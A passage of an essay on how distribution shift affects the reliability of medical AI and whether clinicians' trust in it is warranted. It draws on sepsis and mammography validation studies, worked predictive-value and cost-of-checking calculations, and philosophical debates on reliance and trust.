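# Robustness and Warranted Trust in Medical AI: What Distribution Shift Means for Clinical Reliance

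## What clinicians rely on and how settings change

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from past patients' data and applies them to new patients, for example to mark suspicious areas on a scan, estimate the risk of a complication or draft text about a case. Developers usually test it on data similar to the data it learned from. Hospitals then use it on different patients, with different equipment and care practices, where it may be less accurate. How far clinicians can act on its output without examining the case themselves depends largely on whether it stays accurate in the new setting.

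Sepsis Watch predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from the electronic records of emergency patients. A team at Duke University in North Carolina trained it on visits to Duke's own hospital in 2014 and 2015, and it has run there in routine care since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), a group that includes the model's developers, applied it to 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments of a community health system in Ohio. This is external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four departments. AUROC, the usual summary measure, is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without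 it, where 0.5 is chance.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also reports how often the alarms would have been right. With each department's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 16% and 24% of alarms would have been correct, and the department with the highest AUROC had the lowest percentage. The model ranked patients by risk well across sites, but its alarms would have been a poor basis at any site for giving antibiotics before anyone had looked at the patient. Its developers did not propose that use; they expected a charge nurse or a rapid response team to receive the alerts. The study replayed old records, so no Ohio clinician acted on an alert.

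### Tools and their uses

Sepsis Watch is a risk score, a type of tool that computes a probability from vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and prescriptions. Image readers take in mammograms, retinal photographs or digitised tissue slides and return a score or a marked region. Language models, the newest of the three types in clinics, generate text to summarise records, draft notes and answer questions. Investigators can count the right and wrong outputs of risk scores and image readers by comparing them with a later diagnosis, but for a language model they must first decide what counts as an error in the text.

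The same program can do different jobs. In most countries outside the United States, two people read every screening mammogram, and a panel settles their disagreements. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe three ways to use AI in that process. It can assist a reader, replace one of the two, or triage images by deciding which get one human reader and which get two. On hospital wards, AI mostly takes the form of alerts. In the most autonomous use, the AI's result takes effect without a human reading. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, simulated this use for a Swiss screening programme but noted that it would be neither ethical nor legal in practice.

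These uses differ in how much human scrutiny they leave in place and where they leave it. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one reader with Google's mammography system, human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4% and arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, so part of the work moved to the arbitration panel. The system also abstained (gave no output) on some images, and those cases went back to two human readers. Triage takes human attention away from the images that the software scored low. Alerts carry a similar risk, because a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases gives no timely alarm for the other 40%, and a nurse who is reassured by the lack of an alarm may overlook those patients.

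### Reliability, robustness and trust

Reliability is the share of a system's outputs that are correct in a stated setting. Robustness is how well that reliability holds under a stated range of changes in patients, devices or practice. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight meanings of robustness in 274 publications, including tolerance of missing data, resistance to deliberate tampering and steadiness in new populations or care settings. A system can be robust to one kind of change but not another. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, a program that looks for a lung cancer biomarker on tissue slides had an AUROC of 0.870 to 0.884 across three scanners on slides from one health system, but 0.772 on a small sample of 95 slides from another hospital.

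A model can also be robust without being reliable. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* that the most robust model is one that returns the same output for every input. For example, a program that reports "no cancer" on every mammogram would be unaffected by a change of scanner. In the British data of Kelly and colleagues, where 1.7% of women had a cancer within 39 months, it would be correct for 98.3% of women but would miss every cancer.

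The opposite case is a model that does well on the data used to develop it and badly on other data. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (2026) describes a program that detected 92.7% of cases of eye disease needing referral in the photograph collection it was developed on, and 35.0% in a second collection.

Clinicians rely on a system when they act on its output, check it when they scrutinize an individual output before acting, and trust it when they rely on it with little checking. (Philosophers disagree over whether anyone can trust software in a fuller sense.) A nurse who goes to the bedside because Sepsis Watch raised an alarm relies on it, since she would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but if she examines the patient before calling for antibiotics, she does not trust it. Relying on the alarms but checking them is sensible,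 because there are three or more false alarms for each true one. Clinicians may not trust even a reliable system, and Valan and colleagues remark that an accurate model does not necessarily gain the staff's confidence. The reverse error is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong.

Warranted trust is trust based on evidence that a system is reliable where the clinician uses it. The patients, devices, workflow and period covered by that evidence make up the validated setting. For Sepsis Watch, the Ohio study added four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021 to that setting, but only for predictions on stored records. A hospital outside the validated setting can test the system on its own data before use, which is called local validation, and then keep measuring it once it is running, which is called performance monitoring.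 Monitoring measures performance across many cases and is distinct from checking, which concerns an individual patient.

### Measures of performance

Most tools produce a number, and someone chooses the threshold above which a patient is flagged. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Both describe the tool's output given the patient's disease status. A clinician looking at a flag needs the reverse, the positive predictive value (or precision), which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it.

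A change of setting can affect sensitivity and specificity differently. *Finding Holes*, a paper on a program that recognises a sieve-like growth pattern in prostate cancer, reports that sensitivity was 0.92 on internal data and 0.90 on data from outside laboratories, while specificity fell from 0.93 to 0.70. The program missed a similar share of positive samples on the outside data, but its false alarms rose from 7 to 30 per hundred negative samples. A pathologist could rely on its negative results much as before, but would need to check its positive results more carefully.

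The AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, as *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) stresses. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 turn out to have the condition. A model that gave every patient half their true risk would still rank patients perfectly by risk, but its probabilities would all be too low.

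In 2023, Kelly and colleagues installed Google's system at 12 London screening sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without influencing care. Its AUROC, computed per breast, was 0.98, the same as on the older images. But at the threshold the team had chosen from 2016 data, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, more than twice the first human readers' rates of 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC alone would not have revealed this problem. After about two weeks, the team made the threshold stricter, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

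### Three shifts

Let X stand for everything a system receives about a patient (pixels, laboratory values, the words of a note) and Y for the fact it is meant to predict. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two in a particular setting. Distribution shift is a difference between P(X,Y) in the data behind a model and P(X,Y) where the model is in use. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

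P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of the disease given the findings, and P(X|Y) is the probability of the findings given the disease. Each way of splitting the joint distribution suggests a different thing that can change.

The distribution of inputs, P(X), may change while the relation P(Y|X) stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and Su, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat it as the standard case for imaging in *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis*. It can do harm even though P(Y|X) is unchanged, because a model only approximates that relation, usually best where training data were plentiful.

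The clearest examples come from imaging devices. Blum and colleagues ran one commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from machines of three makes, using a single threshold of 23 on a scale from 0 to 100. Sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and on GE images and 65.7% on Philips images. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, so the true value could be between about 48% and 81%. The difference in scores is less likely to be due to chance. The median score was 3 on Philips machines, compared with 10 and 8 on the others, and a large gap remained after the investigators adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. An executive of the program's manufacturer said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

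Radiologists without AI had found 94.3% of the same Philips cancers, which suggests that the images contained the information needed to detect them. However, most of these cancers were counted because radiologists had found them, which inflates their detection rate. Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 raised the program's detection rate to 77.1%. A new threshold can correct for scores that are uniformly too low, but not for scores that no longer separate sick patients from healthy ones.

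Even the make of a machine doesn't describe it precisely enough. Kelly and colleagues saw recall rates of 10.9% on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on an older one. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) audited British machines for differences in acquisition and image processing, because these too may affect the output of AI software.

A second possibility is that the frequency of the disease, P(Y), changes while patients with the disease, and patients without it, look the same as before. This happens when a tool moves from a referral clinic to general screening, or from an older population to a younger one. Sensitivity and specificity then stay put, and the predictive values do not. If p is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, then

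positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

As an illustration, suppose that sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and that the tool sees 1,000 patients in each of two clinics.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| Correct all-clears | 720 | 882 |
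| Positive predictive value | 69% | about 16% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The model is unchanged, but its flags, which were right two times in three in the first clinic, are right only one time in six in the second. A clinician who learned in the first clinic to act on flags without checking them would bring a bad habit to the second. The clinician would have more reason to trust an all-clear, since one in 442 misses a case in the second clinic, compared with one in 37 in the first.

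The table assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed, but in real populations it often will not. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* (2020) examined the transfer of a model for acute kidney injury from one American health system to five others. All five had lower rates of the injury overall, but three had higher rates of its moderate and severe forms. Severe cases are likely to look different from mild ones in the record, so sensitivity may change along with prevalence. If it does, updating p in the formula would not be enough.

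The third shift is in P(Y|X), where the same findings come to imply a different probability of the outcome. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model trained to predict death from Covid-19 before there were vaccines. Once vaccines arrived, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk, because patients with the same inputs now died less often. The type of shift depends partly on which inputs the model receives, since if vaccination status had been one of them, vaccinated patients would instead have had new values of X.

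Clinical practice and record-keeping change P(Y|X) even when biology stays the same. In the Ohio study, a patient counted as septic only if, among other criteria, a clinician had ordered a blood culture. A hospital whose doctors order cultures more readily would record more sepsis among patients with identical temperatures and heart rates. The definition of sepsis can also vary. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that version 2 of the widely used model from the records company Epic was trained on a different definition, the international Sepsis-3 consensus.

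Clinical routines also create shortcuts, features that predict the answer in the training data but have no stable link to the disease. Huang and colleagues describe how staff tend to X-ray the sickest Covid patients lying down and the others standing, so a model can learn to predict severity from the patient's position. In a hospital that X-rays everyone in bed, position does not indicate severity.

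An effective tool can even change the relation between patients' data and their recorded outcomes. If an alarm leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm. A model retrained on those records would learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Sendak and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe this kind of feedback loop as an unsolved problem for updating Sepsis Watch.

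Hospitals can notice some of these changes sooner than others. A new scanner alters the inputs, which software can compare with the training data on the day they arrive. A change in what the findings mean may leave the inputs looking normal, in which case hospitals can detect it only after confirming the patients' diagnoses. Huang and colleagues regard comparing inputs as more practical, because the alternative requires clinicians to label new cases periodically. But comparing inputs would miss the change in the vaccine example if the patients' images and records looked the same as before.

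## The argument that warranted trust requires robustness

Many writers on medical AI argue that, because a tool's accuracy can change with its setting, clinicians should trust it only if there is evidence that it stays reliable under the changes that will occur in use. The argument has four premises.

1. To trust a tool is to rely on its output with little checking.
2. Clinicians are justified in relying on a tool in this way only if its errors are rare where they use it.
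3. A test of accuracy shows how rare the errors are only for settings like that of the test.
4. Settings of use differ from test settings, or come to differ, in ways that can make errors more common.

Clinicians are therefore justified in trusting a tool only if there is evidence that it is robust, meaning that its errors stay rare despite those differences.

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed this way of understanding trust in 2020, and Ferrario and Loi applied it to physicians in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022). They distinguish a disposition to rely on a system without checking it from a belief that the system deserves such reliance. One of their imagined physicians has used a system many times, knows the kinds of error it makes and has discussed its design with the engineers. Another has heard colleagues praise it and finds the screen easy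 to use. Only the first has good grounds for relying on the system, but both check it very little, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

Ferrario and Loi add a condition, taken from work by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, that the system's actual quality must cause the physician to check less. A physician who has read good test results in a journal but skips checks only because the job leaves no choice does not meet this condition. The condition can be tested experimentally, since people whose trust is warranted in this sense should check more when the system gets worse.

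Other definitions of trust are similar to this one. *Caveat usor* (2023) notes that it resembles the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), an international panel of experts agreed to define trust as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task, and agreed that only warranted trust should be promoted.

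The conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises, which require evidence about the place of use. Evidence of robustness is only one way to meet that requirement. A hospital that has just tested a tool on its own patients knows how often it errs there and does not need to know how it would perform elsewhere. But local evidence can become outdated. If the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat a disease differently, someone has to judge whether the old result still applies. Robustness matters more the more conditions may differ from those of the last good test, so it matters less for a hospital that tests often than for one that relies on the manufacturer's figures.

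### Reliability as grounds for belief

Modern image readers and language models compute their outputs in so many steps that no person can follow them all. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek asked how anyone could justifiably believe the results of such opaque computations. They proposed an answer for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended to medical AI.

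The idea goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process with a high probability of producing true beliefs. A physician may therefore believe the output of an algorithm that, in Durán and Jongsma's words (quoted by Ferrario and Loi), "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results", even if nobody knows how it does so. The grounds for this belief lie outside the algorithm, in what Durán and Jongsma call reliability indicators. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, lists three from research on simulations: a history of successful use, evidence of robustness and support from experts in the field. Ferrario and Loi suggest that a physician could also compare the system's diagnoses with those the physician would have made without it, although this measures agreement, and the physician and the system may make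 the same mistake.

Computational reliabilism partly supports the argument for robustness. Its proponents say that good results on a curated test set are not enough, because a system must be reliable in the context of use. But on this account robustness matters only as a sign of reliability, and a long record of correct results in the same clinic could take its place.

There is some disagreement over who must have the grounds. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* presents computational reliabilism as an externalist theory, in which what justifies a belief may lie outside the believer's awareness. Ferrario and Loi reply that the original proposal never relied on untested reliability, and that someone who thinks justification requires evidence could also accept it. If reliability alone justifies belief, a nurse who has never read a validation study is justified in believing a tool's output whenever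 the tool happens to work at her hospital, even if nobody has tested it there. Warranted trust, as the argument above uses the term, is stricter because somebody must have the evidence. It seems reasonable for the hospital to hold that evidence, as it does for the accuracy of a laboratory's blood tests.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that the most prominent worry in the published commentaries was a different one, about the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. Vandenburgh argues that reliability, however well established, is too weak a condition.

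### Knowledge and the safety condition

Vandenburgh holds that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He starts from the familiar point in epistemology that a person can have a justified true belief without having knowledge. Suppose someone looks at a clock that reads 8:14 and concludes that it is 8:14. The clock has stopped, but the time happens to be 8:14. The belief is true, and it is justified because clocks are good evidence of the time, but the person does not know the time.

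Vandenburgh likens this case to an algorithm that finds the right answer for the wrong reason. His main example, taken from an experiment by DeGrave and colleagues, is a Covid detector that had learned to respond to the space above patients' shoulders on a chest X-ray. Even if such a detector were usually right, its success would depend on how patients happened to be positioned.

He also compares algorithms with statistical evidence in court. If one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, a bus that caused a crash most likely belonged to it, but that probability doesn't justify punishing the company or ending the search for witnesses. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, an algorithm that hardly ever reports it will be right about nearly everyone, even if its outputs have nothing to do with the disease. Vandenburgh argues that people may stop inquiring and act on a belief only when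 they know it to be true. Since trusting an algorithm means accepting its outputs without further inquiry, users should trust it only if they can know that its outputs are true. He notes that the argument depends on accepting knowledge as the standard for belief.

He explains what knowledge adds using the safety condition, which the philosophers Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in every sufficiently similar possible situation in which the person holds the same belief. The belief about the stopped clock is unsafe because a minute later the clock would still have read 8:14 and the belief would have been false. For an algorithm, the relevant situations are the similar ones in which it returns the same output.

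The argument now depends on which situations count as similar. Vandenburgh shows that the average difference between corresponding pixels, a measure readily available to software engineers, can be wrong about this. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel in the X-ray would differ, although the situation would be almost the same. The measure also fails if a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, because the two images match exactly even though the situations are very different.

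Vandenburgh brings distribution shift into the argument by adapting a thought experiment of Goldman's. In Goldman's version, a driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but he does not know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. In Vandenburgh's version, a Covid detector cannot tell Covid from SARS. Where SARS is very rare, the detector is reliable and its diagnoses are safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because any patient it diagnoses with Covid could easily have had SARS instead.

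Suppose that the detector flags every patient with Covid, every patient with SARS and nobody else. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, 100 of its 101 flags are right. If the hospital instead has 100 SARS patients, only 100 of the 200 flags are right. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility becomes "nearby" once its probability, given the algorithm's output, passes some threshold. On that reading, safety in this example depends on the share of flags that are wrong in the hospital using the tool, which is one minus the positive predictive value. An ordinary local validation could measure that share.

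### Is knowledge too high a bar?

Clinicians routinely act on probabilities. If a risk score puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 30%, the clinician can know from it at most that the risk is about 30%. Most Sepsis Watch alarms in the Ohio replay would have been false, but a nurse would still have been right to go to the bedside after hearing one. Vandenburgh can accept this because he requires knowledge only for trust, and he allows users to treat an output as one factor among several.

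The difficulty arises when clinicians do skip the check. A radiologist who clears mammograms knows that some of the women she clears have cancer. If an error of that frequency counts as a nearby possibility, then no all-clear amounts to knowledge, whether it comes from a person or a program, and screening could never proceed on Vandenburgh's terms. If it does not count, the standard is a probability threshold after all, and Vandenburgh does not say where to set it. In medicine, the threshold should presumably depend on how much an error would harm the patient and how much of a burden it would be to look again, neither of which is part of the concept of knowledge.

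Shortcuts are harder for a purely probabilistic view to handle. Suppose the model described earlier, which infers severity from the patient's position, is right 99% of the time in a hospital that X-rays only its sickest patients lying down. While that routine lasts, a clinician will rarely go wrong by accepting its outputs. Vandenburgh would object that a mildly ill patient lying down would have received the same output. He says the test of a shortcut involves hypothetical cases that may never occur in practice. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that nearness depends on probability, because a mildly ill patient lying down is improbable in this hospital and so, by that measure, not near. The safety condition does not decide the case until we give up one of these two readings of nearness.

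A weaker position keeps most of what is useful in his. Once we discover that a tool relies on a shortcut, we know which change of routine would make errors common, and we have reason to think it more likely that the tool will fail without anyone noticing. A clinician can take that into account without asking whether a particular output amounts to knowledge.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation can replace the requirement of knowledge. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, q the chance that a clinician's check catches a wrong output, L the harm of acting on a wrong output, and c the cost of one check, in the same unit as L. On average, a check prevents e × q × L of harm. Skipping it is justified when this is less than the check would cost:

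e × q × L < c, or equivalently e < c / (q × L)

Suppose a check imposes a burden of 2.4 units and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error does 100 units of harm. The threshold is 2.4 / (0.8 × 100), or 3%. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time passes, because a check would prevent only 1.6 units of harm on average.

Now suppose that the 2% comes from a test elsewhere, and that there is a 10% chance that conditions in the clinic differ enough to raise the error rate to 20%. The expected error rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and the tool fails. Even though the test result is the same as before, a 10% chance that it does not apply is enough to make checking worthwhile again.

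| What the clinician has reason to believe | Expected error rate | Harm one check prevents | Is a check worth 2.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test result applies | 2% | 1.6 | No |
| 10% chance of a shift, errors rise to 20% | 3.8% | 3.04 | Yes |
| 5% chance of a shift, errors rise to 20% | 2.9% | 2.32 | No |
| 10% chance of a shift, errors rise to 10% | 2.8% | 2.24 | No |

The last two rows correspond to two kinds of evidence that would restore the case for trust. A hospital could show that its patients and equipment resemble those in the test, which lowers the chance of a harmful shift. A developer could show that errors rise less when conditions change, which is robustness in the strict sense. Either reduction would be enough, and so would half of each together.

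A hospital can do better still by finding out which error rate applies. If the rate is 2%, it skips the checks and accepts 1.6 units of preventable harm per patient. If the rate is 20%, it checks everyone, at a loss of 2.4 units per patient. The average loss is 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 1.68 units per patient, compared with 2.4 for checking everyone without knowing the rate. On these figures, a conclusive local validation would be worth up to 0.72 units for each later patient.

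The rule should be applied separately to flags and all-clears, because their error rates differ. In the earlier illustration of a clinic where 20% of patients had the disease, 31% of flags were wrong but only 2.7% of all-clears were, so at a threshold of 3% the clinician could stop checking the all-clears but would have to keep checking the flags. Clinicians also sometimes overrule a correct output, and c should include the resulting harm.

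A low value of q can mislead. If clinicians catch only one error in ten, the threshold rises to 24%, so a tool that is wrong 20% of the time passes. It passes only because checking catches so few errors, and the sensible response would be to withdraw the tool. The rule compares checking with not checking once a tool is in use. Deciding whether to use the tool at all requires a separate comparison.

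Vandenburgh's algorithm that almost never reports a disease also appears to pass, but only because the illustrative values of c and L are wrong for screening. A program that cleared every woman in the British screening data would be wrong only 1.7% of the time. If mammograms are worth reading, though, the cost of reading one must be less than 0.017 × q × L, which puts the threshold below 1.7%. The program therefore fails, and the argument doesn't need to appeal to knowledge to show this.

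### Whether anyone can trust software

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, rejects the definition of trust that the argument starts from. In his view, people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. He imagines a burglar who notices that a homeowner is out every Monday and plans his break-in around her habit. The burglar relies on her to leave the house, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her in the way that a patient in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years.

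Philosophers explain the difference in various ways. Russell Hardin holds that trusting someone requires believing that they take your interests into account because they are yours. Annette Baier and Karen Jones emphasise goodwill. Others hold that trust creates an obligation, so the trusted person is to blame if she fails to meet it. An AI system has no motives, and when it misdiagnoses someone, people blame the designers, the clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that talking about trusting AI is like talking about trusting the sun to rise.

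Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, answers that applying the interpersonal notion of trust to machines is a choice that needs justification, particularly as philosophers have not agreed on what trust between people is. An older tradition treats trust as the opposite of supervision. Baier, who holds the interpersonal view, also belongs to this tradition, and later wrote that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Another reply, which *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* adopts from the ethicist Georg Starke and colleagues, is that trust in a medical system can be indirect, placed in the people who develop and regulate it.

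*Keep Trusting* and *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* belong to the same unsettled debate, but the case for robustness does not depend on its outcome. Hatherley himself recommends the term "reliable AI" over "trustworthy AI". Anyone who agrees can drop the word "trust" and ask when clinicians are justified in relying on a tool with little checking, without changing the other premises.

Changing the wording does not resolve Hatherley's deeper worry. He expects that if AI outperforms doctors at diagnosis, they will be obliged to defer to it, and patients will then depend on something that cannot care about them. Evidence of robustness does not address that loss of care, but it does bear on the obligation to defer, which exists only where the system is more accurate. Hatherley mentions a 2019 review that searched for comparisons between deep-learning systems and clinicians. Of the 31,587 articles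 it found, only 14 had tested both on the same data.

In the same paper, Ferrario revises the definition he had helped introduce. He now treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. Trust is greater the less effort a person puts into checking and the more confident she is that the system will succeed. People should want their reliance to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. It is appropriate if they follow the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong, efficient if this takes little effort, and calibrated if they rely on the system because of its actual capabilities.

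His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses a program to look for Covid-19 on X-rays. Bob makes good decisions about when to follow the program, but to do so he reads the documentation, interrupts his colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues make equally good decisions with far less effort, so their reliance is more efficient and they trust the program more. If hospital policy required everyone to carry out the same checks, Bob's trust could still grow, because he could become more confident.

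This last consequence is awkward for the argument about robustness, in which the patient's protection comes from checking outputs, not from the clinician's state of mind. The graded view is otherwise an improvement, because it allows for policies between checking every output and checking none. Partial evidence of robustness might justify checking one output in five, for example, or only the borderline scores. Ferrario also concedes that a clinician usually cannot tell at the time whether an output is correct, since she would not need the tool if she could. The decision to check less must therefore rest on evidence gathered beforehand.

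### Explanations as a substitute

Many developers supply explanations with their systems' outputs, for instance by highlighting the part of an image that most influenced the result. Ferrario and Loi think that even if an explanation shows that a system used the right part of an image, clinicians cannot trust the system without studies of its robustness. To replace those studies, an explanation would have to indicate that the system is reliable and, for that reason, justify less checking. In their view it does neither, and studying an explanation is itself a way of checking the system.

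Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a program about a skin lesion but hesitates to overrule it because it is, on average, more accurate than he is. He asks for an explanation and sees that the pixels that most influenced the output lie well away from the lesion, which persuades him to follow his own judgement. The explanation helped him scrutinise one output but did not make the program more reliable. It may, however, have made the combination of program and physician more reliable. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations might justify a patient's trust in that pair, and they accept the odd-sounding result that the public can trust medical AI only if its users do not trust it completely. Experiments are needed to show whether real clinicians catch more errors with explanations.

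Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations can help developers find and remove faults before release, but they argue that the improvement must then show up in tests, and that the tests, rather than the explanations, justify trust. In effect, they prefer evidence of robustness to explanations, adding that nobody should regard an explainable model tested on limited data as more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded on a much larger and more varied set of cases.

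Vandenburgh finds explanations more useful as a source of hypotheses. If an explanation highlights the space above the shoulders, investigators can combine healthy lungs with that background and see whether the model still classifies the image as Covid. But he warns against reading too much into the highlighting, and a small example shows why. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and a program determines x by computing z = x + 0.3xy and outputting 1 whenever z exceeds 0.5. When both are 1, an explanation would reasonably show that y contributed to the result, even though y is irrelevant to the question. Yet the program is never wrong, because z is 0 whenever x is 0 and at least 1 whenever x is 1.

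### Which changes a system must withstand

Human doctors also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, so one may ask why software should have to meet a standard that they do not. Vandenburgh accepts that people can be deliberately deceived. They fall for convincing lies, and could be tricked into taking painted mules for zebras. But visitors to an ordinary zoo can still know that they are looking at zebras, because such tricks are rare there. For both people and programs, what matters is how likely misleading conditions are in the particular setting. He believes that harmful shifts are rare for human perception but a substantial concern for machine learning, which responds to background features that people ignore.

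The Swiss mammograms described earlier fit this view. The program missed far more of the cancers on Philips images than radiologists did, although that comparison rests on few cancers and favours the radiologists. The comparison with humans also matters to the decision rule. If a change of scanner impairs radiologists as much as the program, q falls and a check is worth less, but if it impairs only the program, a check is worth most when the program performs worst.

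No system can withstand every change, so requiring this would rule out all medical AI. Vandenburgh answers that a model needs to be robust to the shifts its users expect to encounter. For deliberate attacks, he adds that securing a system against intruders can be as good as making the model resistant to the attacks. Hospitals have a similar option with ordinary shifts. If a hospital lacks evidence that the program works on images from a certain make of scanner, it can choose not to use the program on those images, which narrows the range of changes the evidence must cover.

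The weakness of this answer is that someone has to list the expected changes in advance and may miss some. A list written in 2019 for a program that reads chest X-rays would have left out Covid-19. Evidence about expected changes lowers the risk of unnoticed failure, but nobody can estimate the remaining risk well, so hospitals have a reason to keep measuring performance after they stop checking individual outputs.

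### What robustness leaves open

Even complete robustness to the expected changes would not be sufficient for trust. A program with a 10% error rate in every hospital would still fail the 3% threshold. A correct output also does not settle what to do, since two patients with the same 10% risk of a complication may reasonably choose differently. *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don’t know* notes in a footnote that Durán and Jongsma themselves say physicians should not defer blindly to algorithms, because treatment involves value judgments.

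In the title of that commentary, Grote adds a further condition, that a system must recognise the limits of its competence. Such a system can abstain and leave the case to a human. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose epistemic humility, the willingness to acknowledge and share the limits of one's knowledge, as a related condition for collaboration between humans and AI.

Abstention can change the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients are imaged on an unfamiliar scanner, where the tool errs 20% of the time, and that it errs 2% of the time on the other 90. The overall error rate is 3.8%, too high for clinicians to skip the checks. If the tool abstains on eight of the ten unfamiliar cases, it answers for 92 patients and makes 2.2 errors on average, a rate of 2.4%. Although the tool is no more accurate on the unfamiliar scanner than before, clinicians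 could then accept the answers it gives. They would have to examine the other eight patients without its help.

This works only if the tool can detect which cases are unfamiliar. It might detect a new scanner from the image, but in the earlier vaccine example it would keep answering with the same confidence. A tool could also keep its error rate low by abstaining on nearly everyone, so hospitals need to know how often it abstains as well as how often its answers are wrong.

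## What can be guaranteed before a system meets new patients

Developers usually set aside some patients' data before training and test the finished model on it. This held-out test gives a guarantee about the model's long-run error rate if future patients are independent draws from the same distribution P(X,Y) as the test patients. Under that condition, if the model is wrong about 40 of 2,000 held-out patients, or 2%, a standard binomial calculation shows with 95% confidence that the long-run error rate is below about 2.6%. A clinic with the 3% threshold from the earlier illustration could then stop checking.

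The calculation works because only chance separates the test patients from the future ones, and the effect of chance shrinks as more patients are tested. Another hospital's patients differ for other reasons, so testing 200,000 patients at the first hospital instead of 2,000 would narrow the margin there but leave the error rate at the second hospital as uncertain as before. The usual test does not reveal this problem. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) point out in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* that splitting one dataset into training and test parts makes the two parts alike by default. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, which draws on 13 clinical datasets and 207,487 patients, reports that ordinary testing overestimated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average.

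### A bound on the error at a new hospital

Computer scientists call the setting that supplied the training data the source and the new setting the target. Data are labelled if they include each patient's true diagnosis. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the target error of a model h:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

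Here d is a distance between the two hospitals' inputs, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of the same type can achieve. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled patients grows.

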